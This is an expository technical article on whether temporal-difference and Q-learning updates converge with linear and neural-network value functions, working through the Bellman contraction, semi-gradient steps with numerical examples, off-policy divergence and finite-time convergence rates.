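# Global convergence of stochastic gradient descent in neural-network value learning

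## How value learning updates a network one step at a time

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and reward. At each step, the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Many methods depend on a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. The agent doesn't know the correct value, so it substitutes the reward it just received plus its current estimate for the new state. It then moves its estimate for the previous state slightly toward that sum.

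When a neural network supplies the estimates, the nudge is one small gradient step on the network's weights. Global convergence means that repeating this step, from any permitted starting weights, leads to the best value function the network can represent. This holds for linear models trained on data from the policy being evaluated, but there is no general proof for deep networks. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, still describe the theory as limited when the model is nonlinear and its weights do not stay close to their starting values.

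Researchers used this kind of training before anyone had worked out the theory. In the early 1990s, it brought TD-Gammon, a backgammon program with a single hidden layer, to superhuman play. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) recounts that the same method then did worse at chess, Go and checkers, and that many researchers concluded backgammon was a special case. Mnih and colleagues trained a much larger network from raw screen images, and it beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven Atari games.

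### Values and the Bellman operator

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability of the next state, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value functions are

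$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

The discount factor keeps these sums finite. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and if no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 10.

A value has to agree with the values that come after it. The Bellman operator expresses this by turning any estimate $V$ into a new one, expected reward plus discounted next-state value:

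$$(\mathcal T^\pi V)(s)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

The true value function is the estimate that this operator leaves unchanged. To see why there is only one, apply the operator to two estimates $V$ and $U$. The rewards cancel, and an average of differences cannot exceed the largest difference:

$$\big|(\mathcal T^\pi V)(s)-(\mathcal T^\pi U)(s)\big|=\gamma\,\big|\mathbb E[V(s')-U(s')]\big|$$
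$$\le\ \gamma\,\max_x |V(x)-U(x)|.$$

So each application shrinks the largest gap between two estimates to at most $\gamma$ times what it was, which makes the map a contraction. With $\gamma=0.9$, fifty applications leave at most about half of one per cent of the original error, whatever the starting estimate.

To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, we take a maximum over next actions inside the expectation: $(\mathcal T Q)(s,a)=\mathbb E[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')]$. This operator is still a contraction, because the maxima of two functions differ by no more than the largest difference between the functions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) bases its analysis on this fact.

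The contraction guarantees convergence if an agent stores one number per state and knows $P$. An Atari screen has far too many possible states for that, and the agent sees only sampled transitions. A network has to generalise from the states it meets to those it does not, and the guarantee no longer applies because the contraction controls the *largest* error over all states, while training on squared error controls an *average*. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) lists the belief that convergence for tables carries over to neural networks as one of the field's practical pitfalls.

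### One step, with numbers

Write $V(s;\theta)$ for a network with weights $\theta$. The agent follows policy $\pi$, moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives $r$. Temporal-difference (TD) learning then makes the update

$$\delta = r+\gamma V(s';\theta)-V(s;\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta V(s;\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\delta$ is the TD error. The sum $r+\gamma V(s';\theta)$ is the bootstrapped target, a regression target that the learner computes from its own current estimate. The update looks like gradient descent on $\tfrac12\delta^2$, but it leaves something out. The weights appear twice in $\delta$, and the update differentiates only $V(s;\theta)$, treating the target as a constant. Hence the name semi-gradient.

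The smallest network that is not linear in its weights has one hidden unit and two weights. Its estimate is $V(x)=c\cdot\max(0,wx)$, where the number $x$ describes the state. In this example, $c=w=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$. The agent moves from $x=1$ to $x=2$ and receives a reward of 1. Its estimates for the two states are 1 and 2, so the target is $1+0.9\times2=2.8$ and the TD error is 1.8. At $x=1$, the derivative of the estimate with respect to each weight is 1, so each weight rises by $0.1\times1.8=0.18$. The last column of the table gives the result of a step that also differentiates the target.

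| | Before | After the semi-gradient step | After a full-gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights $c$ and $w$ | 1, 1 | 1.18, 1.18 | 0.856, 0.856 |
| Estimate at $x=1$ | 1 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| Estimate at $x=2$ | 2 | 2.78 | 1.47 |
| Target for $x=1$ | 2.8 | 3.51 | 2.32 |
| TD error | 1.8 | 2.11 | 1.59 |

The semi-gradient step moved the estimate at $x=1$ toward its target of 2.8, as intended, and reduced the error against that target from 1.8 to 1.41. But the two states share weights, so the step also raised the estimate at $x=2$, which raised the target. The error against the new target is larger than the 1.8 before the step. The agent's next update starts from $x=2$ and may lower the estimate there, so this increase doesn't mean that training will diverge.

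The full-gradient step does shrink the error, but it lowers the estimate for the state the agent just left, even though the agent collected more reward than predicted. This happens because lowering the target was the fastest way to close the gap between the target and the estimate.

Could the semi-gradient be the true gradient of some other loss that nobody has thought of? In general it could not. Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019), in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, give the argument, and a lookup table is enough to follow it. Let $\mu(s)$ be the share of time the policy spends in state $s$. The expected push on $V(s)$ depends on $V(s')$ with strength $\gamma\mu(s)P(s'\mid s)$, and the push on $V(s')$ depends on $V(s)$ with strength $\gamma\mu(s')P(s\mid s')$. If the pushes came from a single loss, these two strengths would be mixed second derivatives of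 it and would have to match. They match for every pair of states only when the agent travels from $s$ to $s'$ exactly as often as it travels back. Few environments are reversible in that sense. (Anything that breaks and stays broken is a counterexample.)

Q-learning makes the same kind of update with a maximum in the target:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta)-Q(s,a;\theta)\Big)\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta).$$

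If the next state in the example offered two actions with estimates 2 and 3, the target would be $1+0.9\times3=3.7$. The target uses the highest estimate whatever the agent does next, so Q-learning can learn from another policy's data, which makes it an off-policy method. The TD example was on-policy because its data came from the policy being evaluated. A Q-learning agent typically takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise, to keep exploring.

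### Minibatches, replay and the target network

The deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm made this update work on a large network. It supplements the basic step with a few techniques that later convergence proofs either model or assume away.

A minibatch is a handful of transitions whose updates the algorithm averages into one step; Mnih and colleagues used 32. They drew those transitions at random from a replay memory that held the most recent million frames of play. Replay lets the algorithm use a single transition in many updates. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and random draws break up the correlation. Replay also damps a feedback loop. If the network assigns the highest value to moving left, new data will come mostly from the left of the screen, and a slight change in its estimates can change the top-ranked action and shift the whole training distribution. Averaging over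 a million frames of older behaviour smooths out these shifts. But the old transitions come from old policies, so training with replay is necessarily off-policy.

In the 2013 algorithm, the weights that computed the target were the same weights that the step was changing. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), added a target network, a frozen copy with weights $\theta^-$ that computes the targets:

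$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big].$$

The algorithm copies $\theta$ into $\theta^-$ every $C$ steps, and the targets stay fixed between copies. The 2015 agent scored above 75% of a professional games tester's level on 29 of 49 games, and disabling either replay or the target network made it perform worse.

That is good evidence that the devices help, but not that they solve the underlying problem. When the two-weight network is trained on its single transition with the target frozen at 2.8, its estimate at $x=1$ settles at 2.8. The estimate at $x=2$ is always twice as large in this model, so it is now 5.6, and the next target jumps to $1+0.9\times5.6=6.04$. Freezing the target keeps training steady between updates to the target, but the target still jumps at each update.

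### Two ways to measure the error

A convergence theorem needs a yardstick, and the obvious one is the gap between the two sides of Bellman's equation. The mean-squared Bellman error is

$$\mathrm{MSBE}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu}\Big[\big(V(s;\theta)-(\mathcal T^\pi V_\theta)(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

It is zero only at the true value function, at least on states that $\mu$ covers. Often no setting of the weights gets it to zero, because the Bellman operator turns a function the model can represent into one it cannot. The projected Bellman error forgives that part of the gap. It compares the estimate with the *closest representable function* to its Bellman update:

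$$\mathrm{PBE}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu}\Big[\big(V(s;\theta)-(\Pi_{\mathcal F}\mathcal T^\pi V_\theta)(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\Pi_{\mathcal F}$ picks the nearest member of a function class $\mathcal F$.

The projected Bellman error can be zero when the mean-squared Bellman error is not. Suppose two states alternate forever, leaving the first gives a reward of 0, leaving the second gives a reward of 2, and $\gamma=0.9$. The model can output only one number for both states. If it outputs 10, the Bellman update gives 9 for the first state and 11 for the second, and the closest single number to those is 10. The projected Bellman error is therefore zero, but the mean-squared Bellman error is 1. The true values are about 9.47 and 10.53.

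For a neural network, much of a theorem's strength depends on the choice of the function class $\mathcal F$. *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) takes $\mathcal F$ to be the network's linearisation, the set of functions obtained by replacing the network with its first-order approximation around a given set of weights. At weights where the expected semi-gradient update vanishes, the Bellman error has no component along any direction in which a small weight change could move the function, so its projection onto the linearised class is zero. Any such point is therefore a global optimum of the projected Bellman error for that class. How much this guarantees depends on how rich the class is, and Cai and colleagues rely on very wide networks to make it rich.

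Why not run ordinary gradient descent on the mean-squared Bellman error and be done with it? The obstacle is the double-sampling problem. The Bellman error at $s$ is the *average* of the TD error $\delta$ over possible next states, but the agent sees only one of them. If it squares the $\delta$ it sees, it gets on average

$$\mathbb E[\delta^2\mid s]=\big(\mathbb E[\delta\mid s]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\delta\mid s).$$

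Suppose $s$ leads with equal chance to a state valued at 10 or a state valued at 0, with no reward, and the estimate at $s$ is 4.5. With $\gamma=0.9$, the Bellman error at $s$ is zero. The observed TD errors are still $+4.5$ and $-4.5$, and their average square is 20.25, all of it variance. Gradient descent on this average would push the 10 down and the 0 up, even though the estimates already satisfy the Bellman equation at $s$.

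The gradient has the same trouble. At state $s$, half the squared Bellman error has the gradient

$$\mathbb E[\delta\mid s]\cdot\mathbb E\big[\gamma\nabla V(s';\theta)-\nabla V(s;\theta)\mid s\big],$$

a product of two averages over the next state. Using one sampled $s'$ in both factors estimates the average of the product instead, which differs by a covariance. Two independent draws of $s'$ from the same $s$ would remove the bias. A simulator that can rewind will supply them, and ordinary experience won't.

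The semi-gradient avoids the difficulty because its second factor, $\nabla V(s;\theta)$, does not involve $s'$. One draw of $s'$ therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the expected update, although that update does not follow the gradient of the Bellman error. A target network helps in a related way. Fan and colleagues point out that when $\theta^-$ is frozen, the variance term no longer depends on the weights being trained, so it cannot change which weights minimize the loss.

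### Five things "converges" can mean

The weakest claim is that the iterates stay bounded. Brandfonbrener and Bruna prove something close to this for a class that includes networks of rectified linear units, in an idealised version of on-policy TD with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. From any starting weights, the size of the value estimate keeps returning, at arbitrarily late times, to about $\|R\|_\mu/(1-\gamma)$ or less, where $\|R\|_\mu$ is the typical size of the expected reward. It may exceed this bound in between, and meeting the bound doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, since a network that outputs zero everywhere also meets it.

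A stronger claim is that training approaches a stationary point, where the expected update is zero. How useful this is depends on how flexible the model is. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) treats the case where $V$ can be any smooth function and the data cover every state. In that case, a stationary point of the TD loss solves the Bellman equation exactly, but this doesn't show that training reaches one. A network is also less flexible than this, so its stationary points need not solve the equation. If the two-weight example starts at $w=-1$, its hidden unit is off in both states, so every estimate and derivative is zero and the weights never move, whatever the rewards.

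Convergence to a fixed point means that the iterates settle on one particular solution, which is the best fit to the targets computed from it. Settai and colleagues prove that this happens at an exponential rate for two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, with added noise and a penalty on large weights. They give a last-iterate guarantee, which bounds the weights at the end of training. An earlier result in the same setting, from 2020, was a best-iterate guarantee, which shows only that good weights occur at some unknown time. The noise and the penalty shift the fixed point, which is not in general the true value function, but Settai and colleagues bound how far off it is.

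Cai and colleagues prove convergence to the minimum projected Bellman error for sufficiently wide networks, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ sampled steps. This convergence does not guarantee correct values, since in the alternating-states example above the projected error was zero but the values at both states were wrong.

The strongest claim is that value learning converges to the true value function. This requires realizability, the assumption that some setting of the weights represents that function exactly. Brandfonbrener and Bruna also prove such convergence for finitely many states, but their theorem requires at least as many weights as states and an environment close enough to reversible for the network being used.

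Researchers do not yet know whether the plain semi-gradient update brings a deep network of ordinary width, whose internal features change as it trains, to the minimum projected Bellman error, or to the true value function where realizability holds, and keeps it there. Convergence cannot be guaranteed in every case, because on-policy TD with a nonlinear model can diverge, so researchers are looking for conditions that a working deep network could plausibly meet. Q-learning adds a maximum over actions and off-policy data, and *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) refers to a "wealth of open problems" in its theory.

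### Fitting the targets and moving the targets

Two separate things can go wrong, and Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023), in *TD Convergence*, have a notation that pulls them apart. They give the weights that compute the target and the weights under training different names, $\theta$ and $w$:

$$H(\theta,w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{s}\Big[\big(\mathbb E[r+\gamma V(s';\theta)\mid s]-V(s;w)\big)^2\Big].$$

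The algorithm holds $\theta$ fixed, takes $K$ gradient steps on $w$, copies $w$ into $\theta$, and repeats. With $K=1$, this is the plain TD update, averaged over the data. With a larger $K$, it is training with a target network, and in the limit of large $K$ it solves each regression completely before updating the targets.

With $\theta$ frozen, lowering $H$ is an ordinary regression problem. It may still be hard, because the loss is not convex in a network's weights and gradient descent could stall at a poor solution, as the two-weight network did at $w=-1$. This difficulty does not come from reinforcement learning, and results about supervised training apply to it directly.

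The other difficulty appears when $\theta$ follows $w$. It remains even if every regression is solved exactly, as in the jump from 2.8 to 6.04, and it can also occur in linear models. Asadi and colleagues describe it in terms of two competing forces. A change in $\theta$ exerts a "target force" on the solution, while an "optimization force" pulls $w$ toward the current target. Training converges if the optimization force dominates.

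Most known theorems handle one of these difficulties by assumption and the other by proof. Fan and colleagues assume that each regression reaches its global optimum, then track how errors pass from one set of targets to the next. Settai and colleagues address both difficulties at once, and their condition makes the same kind of comparison. The rate at which training relaxes toward the best fit for the current targets must exceed a constant that measures how strongly that fit responds when the targets move.

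## Why the update converges for linear models

A linear model computes each state's value as a weighted sum of fixed numbers that describe the state, called features: $V(s;\theta)=\phi(s)^\top\theta$. Training changes only the weights $\theta$. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that TD learning with a linear model converges from any starting weights, provided the data come from the policy being evaluated. Most earlier proofs required as many weights as states, and several researchers had published examples in which nearly the same update diverged. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy reconciled these results by showing that convergence depends on how often training visits each state.

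### The expected update as a linear system

The gradient of a linear estimate with respect to its weights is $\phi(s)$, whatever the weights are. The TD update is therefore

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\phi(s')^\top\theta-\phi(s)^\top\theta\big)\,\phi(s).$$

To average this over a long run, put $\mu(s)$, the share of time the policy spends in each state, on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. Let $P$ hold the transition probabilities under the policy, let $\bar r$ hold the expected rewards, and let the rows of $\Phi$ be the feature vectors. The average step is then $\alpha(b-A\theta)$, with

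$$A=\Phi^\top D(I-\gamma P)\Phi,\qquad b=\Phi^\top D\,\bar r.$$

For a lookup table, $\Phi$ is the identity, so $A$ is $D(I-\gamma P)$. With features, the right-hand $\Phi$ converts weights into values and the left-hand $\Phi^\top$ converts the result back into a step in the weights.

In general $A$ is not symmetric, so TD is not gradient descent on any fixed loss. TD still converges if $A$ is positive definite, meaning that $x^\top Ax>0$ for every nonzero $x$.

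To see why, note first that a positive definite matrix is invertible, so exactly one weight vector $\theta^*$ solves $A\theta^*=b$. Let $e=\theta-\theta^*$ be the distance still to go. An average step changes $e$ by $-\alpha Ae$, and so

$$\|e-\alpha Ae\|^2=\|e\|^2-2\alpha\,e^\top Ae+\alpha^2\|Ae\|^2.$$

When $\alpha$ is small, the middle term outweighs the last one, and the weights get closer to $\theta^*$ wherever they start.

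### Why the matrix is positive definite

Take any nonzero $x$ and let $v=\Phi x$ be the change in values that it produces. Draw a state $s$ from $\mu$ and let the policy move to $s'$. Then

$$x^\top Ax=\mathbb E\big[v(s)^2\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[v(s)\,v(s')\big].$$

Here the on-policy assumption does its work. The distribution $\mu$ is stationary, which means that if $s$ follows $\mu$, then so does $s'$. The averages of $v(s)^2$ and $v(s')^2$ are therefore equal. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product $\mathbb E[v(s)v(s')]$ cannot exceed that common value, which we write as $\|v\|_\mu^2$. Hence

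$$x^\top Ax\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,\|v\|_\mu^2.$$

The right side is positive unless $v$ is zero in every state the policy visits. That case cannot occur if the features are linearly independent and the policy keeps visiting all states.

This inequality throws something away. Lee and Orabona (2026), in *A Single Stepsize Suffices for Unprojected Linear TD(0)*, work with the exact expression, which is

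$$x^\top Ax=(1-\gamma)\|v\|_\mu^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb E\big[(v(s')-v(s))^2\big].$$

The extra term is large when the error changes a lot from one state to the next, so TD corrects such errors faster than the factor $1-\gamma$ suggests. Errors that are nearly the same in every state disappear most slowly.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used the Bellman operator instead, in a way that overcomes the obstacle to the lookup-table proof, which controls only the largest error. The operator also shrinks the root-mean-square gap between two estimates, weighted by the stationary distribution $\mu$, by at least a factor of $\gamma$, because taking the expectation over next states cannot increase a function's $\mu$-weighted mean square. Projecting both results onto the functions the model can represent cannot widen the gap, because the projection minimises the same $\mu$-weighted error. Applying the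 operator and then the projection is therefore a contraction, and its single fixed point is $V_{\theta^*}=\Phi\theta^*$.

So much for the average step. Real steps are noisy, and successive ones are correlated. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy finish with a general theorem on stochastic approximation, the theory of iterations that see only noisy versions of the step they should take. For finitely many states, their conditions are these:

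- The policy can get from every state to every other, and the chain has no fixed cycle. (They add that the second half only simplifies the exposition.)
- The features are linearly independent.
- The step sizes are positive, never increase, and are set in advance. Their sum is infinite, so the weights can travel any distance, and the sum of their squares is finite, so the noise dies out. Steps proportional to $1/t$ qualify.

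The weights then converge to $\theta^*$ with probability 1. This convergence is global in the sense that $\theta^*$ is the only point where the projected Bellman error is zero.

### How far the limit is from the true values

For linear models there is a bound on how wrong the values at $\theta^*$ can be. Write $\Pi$ for the projection, and let $\varepsilon=\|V^\pi-\Pi V^\pi\|_\mu$ be the smallest error that any setting of the weights can achieve. Split the error of the limit into two parts:

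$$V^\pi-V_{\theta^*}=\big(V^\pi-\Pi V^\pi\big)+\big(\Pi V^\pi-V_{\theta^*}\big).$$

The first part is the residual of a least-squares fit and the second is a function the model can represent, so the two are perpendicular and Pythagoras's theorem applies. The second part is also the difference between what the projected Bellman operator makes of $V^\pi$ and what it makes of $V_{\theta^*}$. By the contraction, its size is at most $\gamma$ times the whole error $E=\|V^\pi-V_{\theta^*}\|_\mu$. Hence $E^2\le\varepsilon^2+\gamma^2E^2$, or

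$$E\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the limit is at most 2.3 times as far from the true value function as the best fit is, and with $\gamma=0.99$, at most 7.1 times. The main theorem in the 1997 paper has the weaker factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives 10 and 100 for the same values of $\gamma$. A footnote credits V. Papavassiliou with the improvement. If the model can represent the true value function exactly, the best fit's error $\varepsilon$ is zero and TD converges to the true value function.

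The theorem covers a family of methods called TD($\lambda$), in which a larger $\lambda$ makes the target depend more on observed rewards further ahead and less on the current estimate. One-step TD is the case $\lambda=0$. At $\lambda=1$ there is no bootstrapping, so the average update is steepest descent on the error in the values, and the method converges to the best fit. The factor in the 1997 bound is $(1-\lambda\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which falls steadily to 1 as $\lambda$ increases to 1, though Tsitsiklis and Van Roy cite experiments in which learning was often considerably faster with smaller $\lambda$.

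### Two states, sampled in two ways

A model with a single weight $w$ can show what happens when the visiting frequencies are wrong. Two states have features 1 and 2, so their estimated values are $w$ and $2w$. Every transition leads to each state with probability one half, and $\gamma=0.9$. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero, and $w=0$ represents them exactly.

The expected value of the next state is $1.5w$ from either state, so the average target is always $1.35w$. At state 1 the average TD error is $1.35w-w=0.35w$, and multiplying by the feature gives a push of $+0.35w$. At state 2 the average error is $1.35w-2w=-0.65w$, and the push is $-1.3w$. An agent that follows the chain visits both states equally often, so the two pushes average to $-0.475w$. Now suppose training updates only state 1.

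| Step size 0.1 | Both states equally | State 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in $w$, divided by step size | $-0.475w$ | $+0.35w$ |
| Factor per step | 0.9525 | 1.035 |
| Factor after 100 steps | about 0.008 | about 31 |

The chain, the rewards and the model are the same in both columns. At state 1 the target is 35% above the estimate, and because the two share a weight, raising the estimate also raises the target, so the gap never closes. On-policy, the agent goes on to state 2 half the time, where the estimate is too high, and the updates there keep the weight in check. The proof fails at the step that uses stationarity. When $s$ is always state 1, $v(s)^2$ averages $w^2$, but $v(s')^2$ averages $2.5w^2$ and the product $v(s)v(s')$ averages $1.5w^2$. Multiplying that product by the discount factor of 0.9 gives $1.35w^2$, which is more than $w^2$, so the matrix $A$, here a single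 number, is $-0.35$.

The update can still converge under some wrong distributions. If a share $q$ of the updates goes to state 1, the average push is $(1.65q-1.3)w$, which moves $w$ toward zero as long as $q$ is below about 79%. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) gives the general condition for linear iterations, which is that every eigenvalue of the matrix that multiplies the weights, here $-A$, must have a negative real part. The iteration is then a contraction in some weighted norm. On-policy data guarantee this condition for any environment and any independent features. With other data the condition may fail, and checking it requires knowing $P$, which the agent does not.

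Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that divergence is possible under any sampling distribution chosen without regard to the environment. For any such distribution, one can construct a chain with zero costs and a single feature on which the expected weight grows without limit, as long as the discount factor is close enough to 1. Their construction closely resembles the two-state example, with a next state that does not depend on the current one. The shorter *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* describes the risk of divergence for every sampling distribution that differs from the stationary one. If the difference is small, $\gamma$ has to be very near 1 for divergence to occur, since the mismatch must overcome the margin of $1-\gamma$ in the inequality above.

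The best-known example of off-policy divergence is older and comes from Leemon Baird's 1995 paper *Residual Algorithms*. Its states form a star in which every outer state leads to the centre, the centre leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. One shared weight has feature value 1 at each outer state and 2 at the centre, as in the two-state example. Each state also has its own weight, with feature value 2 at the outer states and 1 at the centre. An agent that followed the transitions would reach the centre in one step and stay there, but Baird's training updates all states equally often.

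With six outer states and $\gamma=0.9$, and ignoring the private weights for now, an update at an outer state pushes the shared weight $w_0$ up by $(0.9\times2-1)w_0=0.8w_0$, and an update at the centre pushes it down by $2\times(2-1.8)w_0=0.4w_0$. One pass over all seven states gives a net push of $+4.4w_0$, whereas an agent at the centre would have produced only the $-0.4w_0$. The private weights partly counteract this growth, but from typical starting weights the whole set still diverges. A richer model would not have helped, because this one has more weights than states and can already represent every possible value function.

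An obvious fix is to reweight the data with importance sampling, which multiplies each update by the probability of the recorded actions under the policy being evaluated, divided by their probability under the policy that collected the data. Over a long trajectory, this weight is a product of many ratios, and Chen and Maguluri call the resulting high variance a fundamental issue in off-policy learning. Methods that control the ratios introduce a bias that remains in the limit.

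### How fast the weights converge

The 1997 theorem gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't rule out impractically slow convergence. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) provides rates by treating TD as if it were gradient descent and checking how much of the standard analysis still applies.

They imagine an algorithm that already knows $\theta^*$ and runs gradient descent on half the mean squared gap between $V_\theta$ and $V_{\theta^*}$. The component of its step toward $\theta^*$ is exactly $\|V_{\theta^*}-V_\theta\|_\mu^2$. For the average TD step, $\bar g(\theta)=b-A\theta$, they prove

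$$(\theta^*-\theta)^\top\bar g(\theta)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,\|V_{\theta^*}-V_\theta\|_\mu^2.$$

This is the positive-definiteness inequality again, with $x=\theta^*-\theta$. TD therefore moves toward the same point as the imaginary algorithm, with at least $1-\gamma$ times the strength. The factor $1-\gamma$ comes from bootstrapping. The analysis also requires a bound on the length of the step. If no feature vector is longer than 1, $\bar g(\theta)$ has length at most $2\|V_{\theta^*}-V_\theta\|_\mu$.

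Put the two facts into the expansion of $\|e-\alpha Ae\|^2$, with $\alpha=(1-\gamma)/4$, and each noiseless step satisfies

$$\|\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\|^2\le\|\theta^*-\theta_t\|^2-\tfrac{(1-\gamma)^2}{4}\|V_{\theta^*}-V_{\theta_t}\|_\mu^2.$$

The squared distance to $\theta^*$ cannot go below zero, so its total decrease is at most its initial value, $\|\theta^*-\theta_0\|^2$. Summing the decreases over $T$ steps therefore shows that the squared value error, averaged over the run, is at most $4\|\theta^*-\theta_0\|^2/((1-\gamma)^2T)$. The same bound holds for the squared value error at the average of the weights.

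A faster rate holds if the features are well conditioned. Let $\omega$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $\Phi^\top D\Phi$. It is near zero when some feature is almost a linear combination of the others, in which case a large error in the weights may barely affect the values. Each noiseless step multiplies the squared distance to $\theta^*$ by at most $1-(1-\gamma)^2\omega/4$, so the error falls exponentially.

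With sampled data, noise slows this down. Bhandari and colleagues first suppose that each transition is an independent draw, with its starting state taken from $\mu$. If training runs for $T\ge(8/(1-\gamma))^2$ steps of size $1/\sqrt T$, the average $\bar\theta_T$ of the weights satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\|V_{\theta^*}-V_{\bar\theta_T}\|_\mu^2\ \le\ \frac{\|\theta^*-\theta_0\|^2+2\sigma^2}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T},$$

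where $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared length of the update at $\theta^*$, in other words the noise that remains when there is nothing left to learn. Neither the bound nor the step size involves $\omega$.

Step sizes that shrink like $1/t$ give a last-iterate guarantee of order $1/T$, but setting them requires knowing $\omega$, and the noise term in the bound is $8\sigma^2/((1-\gamma)^2\omega^2T)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\omega=0.01$, this term drops below the noise term of the $1/\sqrt{T}$ bound only after about 160 billion steps. With a constant step size, which most people use, the weights never fully converge. The effect of their starting point decays exponentially, and they then hover around $\theta^*$ at a mean squared distance proportional to the step size. Bhandari and colleagues read this as support for the practice of starting with large steps and halving them when progress stalls.

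### One trajectory, and the projection step

An agent learns from a single trajectory rather than independent draws, so its weights at time $t$ depend on the states that led to the current one. The expected update given those weights is therefore no longer $\bar g(\theta)$. The bias is small if the weights change little over the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the distribution of the chain's state barely depends on where it started.

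A direct proof that the weights move slowly is circular. The size of a TD step grows with the size of the weights, so bounding the bias requires bounded weights, and showing that the weights are bounded requires a bound on the bias. Bhandari and colleagues avoid this by changing the algorithm. After every step, they rescale the weights if they have left a ball of radius $R$, which must be large enough to contain $\theta^*$. No update can then be longer than $G=r_{\max}+2R$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The earlier rates then hold with $G^2$ in place of $\sigma^2$, multiplied by roughly the mixing time, and with an extra logarithm in the $1/T$ rate.

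(This projection has nothing to do with the $\Pi$ in the projected Bellman error. It shortens a weight vector, whereas $\Pi$ finds the nearest representable function.)

Practitioners do not project, and Bhandari and colleagues use the step mainly to simplify the analysis. They left its removal as an open problem and suspected that it would require further conditions. Srikant and Ying (2019) removed it without such conditions for the $1/T$ rate, using methods from control theory, although their step sizes still depend on $\omega$. Mitra (2024), in *A Simple Finite-Time Analysis of TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, gave a shorter argument by induction. Suppose the expected squared size of the weights has stayed below some bound up to time $t$. Because the chain mixes, the bias from correlated data then adds only a term of order $\alpha^2$ to the next squared error, no worse than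 ordinary noise. The pull toward $\theta^*$ is of order $\alpha$, so for a small enough step size the same bound holds at time $t+1$.

That pull depends on $\omega$, so the argument leaves open the slower rate, which is attractive because it does not depend on $\omega$. Lee and Orabona (2025) closed this gap in *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* by showing that shrinking the usual $1/\sqrt t$ steps by logarithmic factors keeps the weights bounded on average, without projection or reliance on $\omega$. Their 2026 paper gives a single step-size schedule that achieves whichever of the two rates is better for the problem, and its guarantee holds with high probability for a single run rather than only on average over runs. The user no longer needs to know $\omega$, but does need an estimate of the mixing time.

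The trade-off between the two rates may come more from the proofs than from TD. In *Fast and Robust Convergence Rate for TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation*, Kobeissi (2026) uses a constant step size and averaged weights to obtain a $1/T$ rate for the values that does not depend on $\omega$. This rate is sharp to within a factor of 11. The result assumes independent samples, and that assumption cannot simply be dropped. Bhandari and colleagues cite a 1996 example by Györfi and Walk in which the averages of a linear iteration with a constant step size and correlated noise converge to the wrong limit.

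### Redundant features

In practice, the features are often linearly dependent. Features taken from a layer of a neural network, for instance, are not guaranteed to be independent. When some features are redundant, $A$ is only positive semidefinite, and infinitely many weight vectors solve $A\theta=b$.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy noted that one could eliminate the redundant components. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, showed that the algorithm converges without this change, even when the states form a continuum. The weights converge with probability 1 to a bounded set of solutions that all give the same value estimates (except perhaps on states of total probability zero). With finitely many states, redundancy does no harm because every TD step is a multiple of some feature vector, so the weights never move in a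 direction that would leave all the estimates unchanged. $A$ is still positive definite in the remaining directions.

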